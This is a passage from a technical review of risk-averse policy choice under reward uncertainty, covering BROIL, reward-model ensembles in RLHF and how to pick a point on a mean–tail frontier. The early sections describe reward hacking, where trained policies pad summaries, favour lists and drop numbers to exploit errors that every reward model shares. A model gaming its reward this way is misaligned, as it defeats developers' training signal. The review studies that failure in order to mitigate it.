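### Errors that all members share

Eisenstein and colleagues tested what happens when the members of an ensemble make the same errors. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed and fine-tuned each five times on the same preferences, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. These were almost equally accurate on familiar data, with standard deviations of about one percentage point or less. But they scored responses differently when a language model had been trained to produce those responses using one of the reward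 models, and the differences were larger between reward models from different pretraining runs.

This makes the source of an ensemble's diversity important. In best-of-n sampling on a summarisation task, responses chosen by a single reward model beat the starting model's responses 85.3% of the time on average. Ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining runs raised it to 90%. The rule for combining the scores mattered less. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the researchers found the minimum worse overall, though cautious rules did slightly better with smaller reward models on the summarisation task. These results favour caution less than those of Coste and colleagues, who used simulated preferences and ensembles whose members all shared one pretraining run.

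Even the more diverse ensembles left some errors in place. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of answers in list form rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary that claims little is rarely wrong. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training moves the responses far from the preference data, where all the reward models make the same mistakes when they extrapolate.

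If every member of the ensemble overrates padded summaries, no setting of λ or α can correct the error, and even the most cautious policy on the computed frontier may write them. The parcel robot has the same problem with the flower bed, which none of its hypotheses penalises.

Other ways of estimating uncertainty may do better. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) compares a reward model that predicts quantiles of the reward with 14 alternatives, including deep ensembles. One test measures how accurately each method predicts rewards for the half of the test responses to which it assigns the least uncertainty. This is a sensible check on whether low uncertainty goes with low error, but only for responses like those in the test set.

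### Response by response, or over the whole policy

BROIL first averages a policy's reward under each hypothesis, then identifies the hypotheses with the lowest averages. The ensemble rules above are more cautious because they use the worst score for each response separately.

Taking the minimum score across reward models for each response, and then averaging over responses, can select a policy that does worse under every reward model. Suppose a language model receives two equally common types of prompt, and two reward models score its responses. Policy A's responses score 1 under the first reward model and 0 under the second on one type of prompt, and 0 and 1 on the other type. Policy B's responses score 0.3 under both reward models on every prompt. The average of the minimums is 0 for A and 0.3 for B, so the response-by-response rule selects B. But A averages 0.5 under each reward model,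 so the minimum of the averages is 0.5 for A and only 0.3 for B.

The gap depends on how each reward model's errors vary across prompts. Suppose five reward models have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 on each prompt. The lowest of their five scores is on average 1.16 below the true reward, so the response-by-response rule subtracts 1.16 on average, however many prompts there are. Over 100 prompts, each reward model's errors mostly cancel, and the lowest of the five averages is only about 0.12 too low. If each reward model instead makes the same error on every prompt, the errors don't cancel, and both rules subtract 1.16 on average.

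Theoretical papers use both versions. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) defines pessimism for a whole policy, evaluating each policy under the plausible reward parameters that give it the lowest value. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) also starts from a penalty on the policy's average, but for practical optimisation it replaces this with the average of separate penalties. This splits the problem into a small one for each prompt but loosens the guarantee. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on preferences without a separate reward model, and takes the minimum over an ensemble for each response.

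Best-of-n sampling handles each prompt separately, so it has to judge each response individually. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) picks the response with the highest lower confidence bound, an estimate of the reward minus an allowance for error. In training, judging each response individually is attractive mainly because it produces an ordinary reward function that fits into existing software. A better reason can also be that the developer may not accept that good answers to one kind of question make up for bad answers to another. If the developer does accept this trade-off, PG-BROIL's training step applies directly, with the reward models as the hypotheses.

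### Reward-Robust RLHF

The method closest to BROIL's weighted sum comes from Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, who took the idea from Xu and Mannor. Their objective is

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\hat r] \;+\; (1-\lambda)\,\min_i \mathbb{E}[r_i] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL},$$

where $\hat r$ is a nominal reward, the $r_i$ are the reward functions in an uncertainty set, and the averages are over prompts and responses. As in BROIL, λ = 0 is the cautious end. But λ = 1 means trusting one best guess, not averaging over the hypotheses.

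Yan and colleagues build the uncertainty set from one network with five output heads, which takes less computation than training five separate reward models. Each head outputs a mean and a standard deviation for a response's reward. The nominal reward for each response is the mean from the head with the smallest standard deviation for that response.

The first stage of training fits an ordinary reward model to the preferences. The second trains the five heads, each on a random fifth of the data, to match targets computed from the first model's predicted preferences. So if the first model consistently overrates long answers, all five heads learn to do the same. The heads' standard deviations are also a questionable measure of confidence. Each head minimises squared error on a randomly drawn reward, and this error is smallest when the standard deviation is zero, whatever the data. The standard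 deviation that remains after training therefore reflects how much a head has trained on similar examples, not how often it is wrong.

The formula averages rewards over the whole policy before taking the minimum. But when Yan and colleagues discuss their experiments, they describe taking the minimum reward for each response, so they probably trained on the more cautious objective.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was trained with PPO at six values of λ and tested on 16 benchmarks, none of which it was directly trained on. The table gives the plain average, in per cent, of the 15 benchmarks scored by accuracy, along with the result on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

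| λ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average after 200 steps | 63.1 | 63.1 | 63.4 | 63.6 | 63.2 | 62.8 |
| Average after 800 steps | 64.0 | 64.0 | 64.1 | 63.9 | 63.7 | 63.0 |
| GSM8K after 800 steps | 35.7 | 35.7 | 36.2 | 36.4 | 33.9 | 31.5 |

The starting model averaged 62.8 and scored 33.2 on GSM8K. Yan and colleagues recommend λ = 0.4 or 0.6. They report that after 800 steps, accuracy was 2.42% higher than in standard RLHF at λ = 0.4 and 2.03% higher at λ = 0.6. These are evidently relative gains, since the averages differ by only 1.1 and 0.9 percentage points. GSM8K accounts for 40% to 50% of the relative gain at both settings.

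Some weight on the minimum does seem to help, particularly in longer training, but the sweep gives little guidance on how much to use. After 800 steps, all settings of λ from 0 to 0.6 are within 0.2 points of each other, and the paper gives no error bars. One sign of the noise is that the starting model scores 61.7 on a test of emotional intelligence in one of the paper's tables and 64.9 in another, a difference as large as the whole spread across λ. Using the minimum alone (λ = 0) did almost as well as the best setting, although Yan and colleagues argue that it is too conservative and leads to mediocre performance. They also say that λ = 0.4 and 0.6 limited the decline on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, but after 800 steps both scored 63.5, against 63.6 for standard RLHF and 63.8 for the starting model.

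The gains may come from a weaker training signal rather than from hedging between hypotheses, because taking the minimum narrows the range of rewards. Yan and colleagues demonstrated the effect of a weaker signal with random rewards. Training on them damaged the model most, training on the minimum of five random rewards damaged it less, and training on a constant reward damaged it least. A weak signal can't be the whole explanation, since the model at λ = 0.4 improved on the starting model by 1.3 points and the one at λ = 1 by only 0.2. Training on the minimum of the heads also beat training on the maximum on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. Yan and colleagues conclude that underrating responses does less harm than overrating them, perhaps because a prompt usually has several good answers, so the model can miss one and still give another.

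The paper acknowledges that the method can't prevent reward hacking when all heads make similar errors, and predicts that better reward models and training data will matter most in the long run.

### One formula for the ensemble rules

Developers chose between the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty mainly by trial and error. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one expression. They treat the reward of each response as uncertain, with a distribution p, and let an adversary replace p with a worse distribution Q. The adversary pays β times the KL divergence between Q and p, so large changes are expensive. The worst result it can achieve is

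$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big) = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

This is the entropic risk measure with η = 1/β, which Javed and colleagues had already tried in PG-BROIL. They applied it to a policy's average return under each hypothesis. Hahami and colleagues apply it to each response, so their version doesn't take into account that errors on different prompts can cancel out.

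Two of the ensemble rules are the limits of this measure: the effective reward $\tilde r$ approaches the mean when β is very large and the minimum as β approaches zero. If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², it is exactly

$$\mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

This is the variance penalty with c = 1/(2β). For other distributions it is an approximation that leaves out asymmetry and heavy tails.

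Hahami and colleagues illustrate the approximation with an ensemble of ten in which eight members give a response a high reward and two a low one. If the high rewards are 2 and the low ones −2, the mean is 1.2 and the variance 2.56:

| β | Exact effective reward | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.3 | −1.52 | −3.07 |
| 0.01 | −1.98 | −126.8 |

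At β = 1 the variance penalty isn't cautious enough, because it doesn't account for the asymmetry. At small β the penalized reward falls far below −2, the lowest reward that any member gave, and no weighting of the members could produce an average that low.

With the formula, developers could set c from the distance penalty that RLHF already uses instead of tuning it. Coste and colleagues' PPO runs, which provide a rough check, used a distance penalty of β = 0.01 and a variance penalty of c = 0.5, while the formula would give c = 50. In the example above, a β of 0.01 makes the exact formula almost the same as the minimum. With penalties this small, setting c from β leaves developers little choice between the mean and the minimum. Hahami and colleagues tie the two settings together for simplicity but say that they needn't be equal, since one controls distance from the starting model and the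 other controls doubt about the reward. A separate multiplier would restore the choice, but developers would have to tune it.

For ensembles of 3 to 10 members, the paper recommends the variance formula because such small samples give too little information about the rest of the distribution. But even the variance has a relative error of about 71% with five members, and the formula is only safe when β is large compared with the disagreement between members. For heavy-tailed rewards, the paper suggests CVaR instead.

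The derivation is pessimistic because it is meant to protect against reward hacking, and it doesn't prove that one should be cautious. Hahami and colleagues also derive a Bayesian version without an adversary, in which both minus signs become plus signs and uncertainty raises the effective reward. In the example with ten members and β = 1, the effective reward would be 1.78 instead of −0.46. The paper explains how the rules are related, but it has no experiments to show which works best.

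### What the published curves measure

The same letter λ has several meanings in these papers, and their curves measure different things:

| Work | What λ stands for | Value that ignores disagreement | Results reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Weight on expected return | 1 | Expected return against tail return |
| Yan and colleagues | Weight on nominal reward | 1 | Benchmark scores at six values of λ |
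| Coste and colleagues | Multiple of the variance | 0 | Gold score against distance from the start, and final gold score by setting |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Penalty for leaving the start | None | Score from a larger reward model against distance from the start |
| Hahami and colleagues | Multiple of the variance, set to 1/(2β) | 0 | Effective reward against β for one example |

Only BROIL's curve is a frontier between mean and tail performance across reward hypotheses. The curves of reward against distance show a different trade-off, between a higher score and staying close to the starting model. Yan and colleagues run the sweep needed to trace a frontier, but they don't report the trained models' nominal or worst-case reward.

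Several papers that do use CVaR take the tail over outcomes rather than over possible reward functions. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) trains on the worst outcomes under one existing reward model. So do Liu and colleagues, whose "risk frontier" is the best achievable CVaR at each tail share. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) uses the same weighted sum as BROIL for diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. Its λ is the weight on CVaR, so λ = 0 is risk-neutral, and its tail consists of the model's own samples. If the reward model overrates padded answers, all three methods treat those answers as good outcomes and leave them out of the tail.

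Yan and colleagues could draw the missing frontier without training any more language models. They could have each of their six trained models answer a fresh set of prompts, score every answer with all five heads, and average the scores for each head. The mean and the minimum of the five averages would give one point per model. The models may have moved different distances from the starting model, so the plot should state the distance for each point. Training has already exploited the errors of these five heads, so separately trained reward models, preferably with different pretraining, would give a fairer score.

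## How do people choose a point on the frontier?

Brown and colleagues treat λ as the user's tolerance for risk, but their main text doesn't explain how a user would determine it. They also warn that people can make or interpret such trade-offs incorrectly. In practice, people either state a preference in some form, apply a rule that doesn't require one, or look at the results and pick a point.

### Stating a price

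The most direct approach is to say how much expected return one would give up for a unit of tail return, and derive λ from that. Since λ corresponds to a price of (1 − λ)/λ, a price of p gives

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{1+p}.$$

If the parcel robot's owner would pay 0.05, then λ is about 0.952 and the robot takes Edge.

She doesn't have to be that exact, because any exchange rate between 0.006 and 0.08 leads to Edge. Once the planner has computed the frontier, she can also answer questions about specific moves instead of naming a number. Would she give up 0.2 of expected return to raise the tail return from −40 to −6? If so, would she give up another 0.8 to raise it to 4? On an exact frontier, the exchange rate never improves as tail return increases. If she rejects one move, she would therefore reject all the more cautious ones too, provided she doesn't value extra tail return more as she gets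 more of it. The planner can start in the middle and halve the list with each answer, so four questions are enough to choose among 16 corners.

The hard part is knowing how much expected return a unit of tail return is worth, because this depends on α and, for inferred rewards, on how the rewards were scaled. Valuing a unit of tail return at 0.05 units of expected return leads to Edge at α = 0.9 but to Through at α = 0.5.

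Some people may find it easier to say how heavily the bad hypotheses should count. In the soft-robust objective, a hypothesis that lies wholly in the tail counts f times as much as its probability alone would warrant, where f = (1 − λα)/(1 − α). Solving for λ gives

$$\lambda = \frac{1 - f(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}.$$

At α = 0.95, counting the tail double means setting λ ≈ 0.947, while λ = 0.5 counts it 10.5 times. Asking how many times to count the tail suits an owner who is cautious because she doubts the posterior. If she trusts the posterior but minds a large loss more than she values an equal gain, it is more natural to ask how much expected return she would give up to improve the worst-case return.

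### Setting a floor

To set a floor, the owner names the lowest tail return she will accept, and the planner maximises mean return subject to that limit. This works well when a particular level matters, such as the largest repair bill she could pay.

Without such a level, a floor can make a poor trade between mean and tail return. A floor of −30 gives a mixture of about 71% Through and 29% Edge, with a mean of 4.94. Raising the tail return by another 24 units would lower the mean by only 0.14, but the owner never learns this. A floor of 4 has the opposite problem, since the last 10 units lower the mean by 0.8. It therefore makes sense to check the exchange rate at the solution, which the solver reports anyway, before settling on a floor.

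One can also reverse the rule and cap the loss of expected return, say at 5%. But a percentage cap makes sense only if the return scale has a meaningful zero. The highest mean available to the parcel robot is 5, so a 5% cap allows a loss of 0.25, which permits Edge but not Detour. If every trip also earned a fixed fee of 95, the cap would allow a loss of 5 and Detour would easily qualify, even though the fee is the same for every route.

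### The case for the knee

Under the knee rule, people choose the point where the exchange rate worsens sharply, without having to state a preference. Yu, Jin and Olhofer write in *A Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithm for Finding Knee Regions* (2021) that knees are considered the naturally preferred solutions, especially when the decision maker knows little about the problem beforehand. Heidari, Qing and colleagues write in *Finding Knees in Bayesian Multi-Objective Optimization* (2022) that decision makers without prior knowledge of the problem will often choose the knee.

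The claim that people choose knees seems to have little support. Heidari and colleagues cite Branke and colleagues, who argue in their abstract that knees are the most interesting solutions, but that isn't evidence that people choose them. Heidari and colleagues' own experiments tested how quickly an algorithm finds the knees of mathematical test functions, and involved no decision makers.

A better argument for choosing a sharp knee, which doesn't depend on what people usually do, is that it is never very far from what anyone would have wanted. Suppose the planner knows nothing about the parcel robot's owner. If it picks Edge, she loses 0.2 units of mean return if she cares only about the mean, or 10 units of tail return if she cares only about the tail. She could lose 44 units of tail return if it picks Through, or 1 unit of mean return if it picks Detour, which is five times the mean loss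 from Edge.

*Minimum Manhattan Distance Approach to Multiple Criteria Decision Making* (Chiu, Yen and Juan, 2017) adds two practical reasons: preferences are hard to quantify, especially with many objectives, and a method that relies heavily on subjective inputs may neglect information in the shape of the frontier. The paper's method expresses each change in a measure as a percentage of that measure's full range on the frontier, then adds up the percentages. Moving from Through to Edge loses 20% of the range in mean return and gains 77% of the range in tail return, for a net improvement of 57%. Moving on to Detour loses 80% and gains 23%, so the method stops at Edge.

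### The price hidden in the knee

Chiu and colleagues say their method avoids preference values set by the decision maker, but they also prove that it is equivalent to a weighted sum in which each measure's weight is 1 divided by its range. The parcel robot's frontier spans 1 unit of mean return and 44 units of tail return, so the method gives a unit of tail return 1/44 (about 0.023) as much weight as a unit of mean return, which is the same as setting λ = 0.978.

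So the rule does contain an exchange rate, but nobody chose it, because it depends on which policies happen to lie at the two ends of the frontier. Adding the risky Gamble route lowers the rate to about 0.0034, so the rule selects Through, as the distance measure did. The robot becomes less cautious because of a route its owner may never have considered.

*Post-hoc Selection of Pareto-Optimal Solutions in Search and Recommendation* (2023) gives another definition of the knee, as the solution that is best for most settings of the weights. The result depends on how one spaces the settings, and choosing a spacing means making an assumption about what people want. If one spreads λ evenly from 0 to 1, Detour is best for 93% of values, Edge for 7% and Through for less than 1%. If one first rescales both axes to run from 0 to 1 and then spreads the weights evenly, Edge is best for 57%, Detour for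 22% and Through for 21%.

The same paper lists other automatic rules. One picks the point closest to an ideal point that has the best value on every measure. Another picks the point that forms the largest rectangle with a reference point at the opposite corner. If the axes are rescaled and the reference point is set to the worst value on each, both rules pick Edge from the three original routes and switch to Through when Gamble is added.

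Automatic rules can disagree when the frontier has no knee. On a straight frontier, Chiu and colleagues' method scores every point equally, while the rectangle rule picks the midpoint. Heidari and colleagues tried two rules on a test function whose frontier bends away from the best values of both objectives. The rule that measures distance from the line between the frontier's ends returned one of the ends, and the rectangle rule returned a point near the middle.

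Sometimes people do prefer the knee. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) gives the example of a cloud provider whose customers compete for shared machines. The provider wants to treat customers of the same class fairly, so it looks for a balanced solution. That reason doesn't apply to mean and tail return, which aren't customers with equal claims. The same review says that decision makers are also relatively often more interested in the extremes, and someone responsible for a dangerous machine may have good reason to choose the cautious end of the frontier.

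*Multi-Objective Recommendations* (2021) says that without a decision maker, one can only "guess" the best solution. A sharp knee is a reasonable guess and a good first suggestion to show an owner, along with the trade-off it implies. It is less suitable as a default that nobody revisits.

### A knee that the numbers don't show

People can also easily see a knee where there isn't one. *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty* (Norris, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses simulation to study how to distribute 20 military assets among eight bases before a conflict begins. The uncertainty is about which bases an adversary will threaten, not about the reward, and the axes aren't the mean and tail return used for BROIL. But choosing a point on the curve still means deciding how cautious to be.

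The planner has a robustness setting that controls how strongly its training scenarios concentrate the threat on the most valuable bases. Norris and colleagues raised this setting from 0 to 0.8 and scored each placement on 50 new, more hostile scenarios, calling the result the worst-case score. The loss from raising the setting is the percentage drop in the average strategic value of the chosen bases.

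| Robustness setting | Worst-case score | Share of the full gain | Cost | Share of the full cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2612 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 0.2612 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.2596 | −3% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.2596 | −3% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.2708 | 20% | 2.1% | 19% |
| 0.8 | 0.3088 | 100% | 10.7% | 100% |

Norris and colleagues say in a figure caption that a setting of 0.4 "captures most of the robustness gain" and lowers expected return by 2.1%, compared with 10.7% at 0.8. The table shows that 0.4 gives a fifth of the gain for a fifth of the loss in expected return. Elsewhere they contradict the caption, correctly saying that most of the gain lies between 0.4 and 0.8.

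The caption gives the costs of both settings but the score of only one, so readers can see the saving but not the loss in score. Comparing total scores instead of gains would also mislead, because the score at 0.4 is 88% of the score at 0.8, but the score at 0 is already 85% of it.

The planner gains about 0.47 units of score for each unit it gives up between settings of 0 and 0.4, and 0.44 between 0.4 and 0.8, with 10.7% counted as 0.107. This exchange rate worsens by only about 6%, compared with the 14-fold jump at Edge. Starting from the slightly lower score at 0.2 makes the decline about 24%, which is still mild. The settings that gave up nothing also didn't raise the score, although Norris and colleagues describe the first half of the sweep as nearly free.

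For someone with a fixed exchange rate, 0.4 is the best of these settings only if she requires between 0.44 and 0.47 units of score for each unit of strategic value lost. If she would accept less, 0.8 is best, and if she requires more, 0 is best. Someone who can't accept losing more than about 2% of strategic value could still be right to choose 0.4, but her reason would be that limit and not a knee in the frontier.

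Even this small bend may be noise. The figures are averages over five random seeds, and the table has no error bars. The planner ranks the bases and fills them in order, so its placement changes only when two bases swap ranks. The point at 0.4 could therefore be an average of runs in which nothing changed and runs in which a lot did, which would put it near the straight line regardless of the individual placements. A second sweep used ten seeds but did not report costs. In that sweep, a setting of 0.4 achieved only 8% to 10% of the gain for the same region and about 3% for a European one, with little difference between the two planners used.

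### Scoring on the true task

Javed and colleagues picked λ for TrashBot and Boxing by testing several values on the real task. This requires access to the true reward, which the method assumes is unknown.

The method also doesn't measure how much caution is worth. Suppose the parcel robot's owner could score every route under the true reward. She would choose Through if the grass is harmless and Detour if it hides holes. She would never choose Edge, because a hedge is valuable only when you don't yet know which hypothesis is true.

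Averaging true scores over many tasks doesn't show how much risk to accept. If the posterior is right and the planner is exact, the average true score over many such tasks approaches the expected return, which λ = 1 maximises by definition. If a lower λ reliably scores higher on average, the posterior must be wrong or the training must have fallen short. That may justify the lower setting in practice, but it isn't evidence about anyone's tolerance for risk.

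### Letting people see the behaviour

The last option is to show people what the policies do. Brown and colleagues' gridworld figures come close to this. The figures show each distinct policy as arrows on the grid, with one value of λ that produces it, so a reader can compare a handful of routes instead of thinking about a continuous parameter.

However, watching a policy doesn't reveal its risk. In a video filmed on harmless grass, Through looks like the fastest route. The owner would also need to see what each route is worth if there are holes, and how likely holes are. Brown and colleagues also warn that their policies may not match people's intuitions about safe behaviour. In their gridworld, the most cautious policy for plain return cuts through a red cell, so someone who wanted a careful robot might reject it on sight.

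Her choice may also be better evidence about the reward than about her attitude to risk. If she rejects Detour because it crosses her new flower bed, the robot has learned about a penalty missing from its list. If she rejects Through because she remembers digging holes there, the robot should raise the probability of holes. If it instead records either choice as a value of λ, it will carry the mistake over to unrelated decisions, such as whether to cross an unfamiliar patch of floor. It should ask for her reasons before changing λ.

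Norris and colleagues describe an interface that shows a commander the top three placements and explains in plain language what each one protects against and what the commander gives up by choosing it. It also warns the commander when the recommendation depends heavily on the choice of scenarios. None of their five experiments tests the interface with people, and Brown and colleagues' two case studies don't include users either, so neither paper shows whether people choose well when given a frontier.

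An experiment could at least show which rule people follow. One group would choose among Through, Edge and Detour, and another among the same three plus Gamble. If people look for the knee, the second group should shift from Edge towards Through. If each person trades expected return against worst-case return at a stable rate, the only change should be that a few people who would have chosen Through choose Gamble instead.

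## Does the shape carry over from benchmarks to real tasks?

A frontier traced in simulation could carry over to a real task in three senses. The strongest claim is that the λ that worked in simulation will also suit the real task. A weaker claim is that the knee will sit at a similar exchange rate between expected and worst-case return, so the simulation at least shows how much expected return must be given up to improve the worst case. The weakest claim is that the real frontier will have a knee.

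These claims can hold or fail separately. Suppose an owner measures every return in euros and would always give up five cents of expected return for a euro of tail return. She can set λ to 0.952 on every task, even where the frontier is straight, because λ describes her preferences. Inferred rewards have no common unit, so a λ copied from one task to another doesn't express a stable preference, and only results can justify it.

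### Copying λ

Javed and colleagues report PG-BROIL's results at λ = 0.8 for TrashBot, 0.3 for Boxing and 0.15 for Reacher. They present only the first two as the best values. How far apart these settings are depends on how one expresses them. For an exact planner, they would mean:

| Task | λ | α | Highest price paid per unit of tail return | Weight of a tail hypothesis, relative to its probability | Total weight on the tail |
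|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrashBot | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 4.8 times | 24% |
| Boxing | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 7.3 times | 73% |
| Reacher | 0.15 | 0.9 | 5.7 | 8.7 times | 87% |

The Reacher arm is about 23 times as cautious as TrashBot when caution is measured by how much expected return could be given up for each unit of worst-case return, but less than twice as cautious when it is measured by the weight on each reward hypothesis in the worst-case tail.

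If returns are roughly normal, the difference in α doesn't explain the gap in λ, because λ = 0.8 at α = 0.95 gives the same policy as λ ≈ 0.76 at α = 0.9. But the normal formula is unreliable when the tail consists of one or two sampled reward functions, as it did here.

Some of the difference in the best λ between tasks could be noise. When Javed and colleagues replaced CVaR with the entropic measure, TrashBot's best λ moved from 0.8 to 0.7, so a difference of 0.1 may not be due to the task. The gaps between TrashBot and the other two tasks are much larger, but the demonstrations also differed. A person drove TrashBot, whereas partly trained agents produced the demonstrations for Reacher and Boxing, which the researchers ranked by their true scores. It is also unclear how they normalised the reward weights, and Boxing and Reacher had only three random seeds each. The three values are therefore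 weak evidence that no single λ suits every task, and they don't show what the right value depends on.

The parcel robot gives a stronger reason for doubt. At α = 0.9 and λ = 0.95, the robot takes Through if the probability of holes is 5%, Edge at 10% and Detour at 15%. A simulation would have to get this probability right to within a few percentage points for the same λ to produce the same behaviour in a real field.

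### How a benchmark's design sets the exchange rate

The Pointmass task has one region of uncertain cost between the start and the goal, a rare and severe penalty for entering it, and a way round. With only one uncertain number, two quantities determine where a policy lies on the plot: its distance penalty and the number of steps it spends in the grey region. Each grey step adds 5 to the mean and subtracts 500 from the tail return. If avoiding one grey step adds x to the distance penalty, the exchange rate is

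$$\frac{5 + x}{500 - x}.$$

The designers chose everything in this formula, since the 5 and the 500 come from their prior and x comes from the map they drew.

Whether the frontier has a knee depends on the map. Suppose the robot can avoid half of the grey steps by shifting its path slightly, so that x is close to 0, but avoiding the other half requires a long detour, with x = 50. The exchange rate then rises from 0.01 for the first half to 0.12 for the second, which is a knee about as sharp as the one at Edge. If x were the same for every grey step, the frontier would be straight.

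The prior decides where the knee sits. The table changes only the severity of the worst penalty, which keeps its probability of 5%, and ignores distance:

| Worst penalty per grey step | Mean reward per grey step | Exchange rate for avoiding the region |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 27.5 | 0.55 |
| −500 (as published) | 5 | 0.01 |
| −600 | 0 | 0 |

If the penalty is worse than −600, the region is bad on average, so avoiding it improves both mean and tail return. The published value is close to that limit, so caution appears to require giving up very little mean return. By the same calculation, avoiding the uncertain region means giving up 0.7 units of mean return per unit of tail return gained in Reacher, and 2 units in CartPole. This basic ratio therefore differs 200-fold across three tasks by the same researchers.

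The version of Reacher with a learned reward has only part of this design, because the uncertain region was in the arm's way in only some layouts. The arm and its posterior were the same in every layout, but the published figures are averages over the layouts, so they don't show how much the trade-off changed between them.

Designing tasks like this makes sense for checking that an algorithm responds to λ, since the response wouldn't show up in a task without a trade-off. Brown and colleagues' factory, where repairs cost more on average than neglect but avoid its heavy-tailed costs, serves the same purpose. But because researchers chose these tasks for their trade-offs, we can't use them to estimate how often real tasks contain one. One NeurIPS referee called Brown and colleagues' experiments "a bit toy and small-scale", and another asked for tests in health care.

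### What a real task may change

A real task usually has many uncertainties, and the frontier depends on how they are correlated. Suppose the tall grass consists of ten patches, each of which hides holes with probability 0.1. If the patches are all alike, this is the original problem. If they are independent, and each one with holes causes a tenth of the original loss, the routes have the same means as before but much better tails at α = 0.9:

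| | All patches alike | Independent patches |
|---|---|---|
| Tail return of Through | −40 | −4.2 |
| Tail return of Edge | −6 | 2.6 |
| Tail return of Detour | 4 | 4 |
| Exchange rate, Through to Edge | 0.006 | 0.029 |
| Exchange rate, Edge to Detour | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Values of λ that select Edge | 0.926 to 0.994 | 0.64 to 0.97 |

The knee is still at Edge and is slightly sharper, with a 19-fold rise in the exchange rate. But both rates are five to seven times higher, and λ = 0.9 now selects Edge instead of Detour. A real field would probably lie between these cases, because soil that hides holes in one place is more likely to hide them nearby. If some patches took less time to avoid than others, the robot could avoid them one at a time, starting with the quickest to avoid. The single knee might then become many small corners.

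A real task may also lack a safe detour. Suppose Detour has its own hidden hazard, which has a probability of 0.1, never occurs together with holes, and lowers Detour's return from 4 to −6. Detour's mean is now 3 and its tail return is −6, so Edge dominates it. If the robot may not randomise, only Through and Edge are left, and there is no knee. If it may randomise, the most cautious policy takes Edge on 45% of trips and Detour on 55%, with a mean of 3.8 and a tail return of about −0.5. There is then still a knee at Edge, but the best tail return has fallen from 4 to below zero.

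Finally, someone has to estimate the penalties and probabilities for a real robot, usually from data that contain few or none of the rarest outcomes. In Pointmass, a 20% error in estimating how bad the rarest outcome is (−600 instead of −500) would remove the trade-off before distance is counted.

### Evidence from other fields

A limited search found no physical robot experiment that measured the frontier between mean and tail return under reward uncertainty. The search did not cover medical or driving data, so such frontiers may exist there. Javed and colleagues used only simulated tasks. The closest evidence comes from engineering design and environmental planning, but none of it concerns uncertain rewards.

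Researchers who develop algorithms for tracing frontiers have had a similar worry about their test problems. *Regular Pareto Front Shape is not Realistic* (2019) points out that most well-known scalable problems have the same type of frontier, which is triangular with three objectives. When the objectives were generated independently instead of derived from a chosen frontier, the triangle came out upside down. The choice of test problems can completely change which algorithm looks best, according to *Large Language Model-Based Benchmarking Experiment Settings for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025).

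Tanabe and Ishibuchi (2020), in *An Easy-to-use Real-world Multi-objective Optimization Problem Suite*, collected 16 engineering problems to provide a more realistic test. Five have two objectives, which makes their frontiers easy to inspect:

| Problem | Design variables | Shape of the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Four-bar truss | Continuous | Convex |
| Hatch cover | Continuous | Convex, with a sharp knee |
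| Reinforced concrete beam | Partly discrete | Partly convex, partly concave |
| Pressure vessel | Partly discrete | Mostly convex, with a dent and gaps |
| Coil spring | Partly discrete | Partly straight, partly convex, with gaps |

Both objectives are minimised, so a "convex" frontier here is an upside-down version of the shape that randomised policies always produce. The irregular frontiers all belong to problems with discrete choices, which fits the earlier finding that dents appear when a planner can't mix its options. Tanabe and Ishibuchi describe a sharp knee in only one of the five, which is the useful observation for a robot that may randomise.

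Even that knee may come partly from how they set up the problem. Hatch cover design originally had one objective and several constraints, and they made the total constraint violation a second objective. A constraint adds nothing to that total once the design satisfies it, which puts a kink in the second objective. They converted constraints this way in every two-objective problem except the truss.

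Raw exchange rates mean little across tasks because they depend on the scale of each objective. In the truss task, the first objective ranges from about 1,200 to 2,100 along the frontier and the second from 0.00028 to 0.0034, so the average exchange rate is almost 290,000. Comparing knees between tasks requires common units or rescaled axes.

Studies of planning under deep uncertainty are closer to BROIL's question, because they compare average with worst-case performance. Deep uncertainty means that planners can list possible futures but can't agree on their probabilities. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) checks how often different measures rank a pair of options in the same order in three water-management problems. The table shows the agreement between the mean over all scenarios and the worst case. Its last column follows from the other figures, because two options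 on the frontier always rank in opposite orders on the two measures. A problem with few such pairs can therefore have only a few options on its frontier.

| Problem | Options | Scenarios | Pairs ranked the same way | Most options the frontier can hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adelaide, water supply | 72 | 125 | 41% | 55 |
| Lake Como, irrigation | 19 | 28 | 90% | 6 |
| Lake Como, flooding | 19 | 28 | 95% | 4 |
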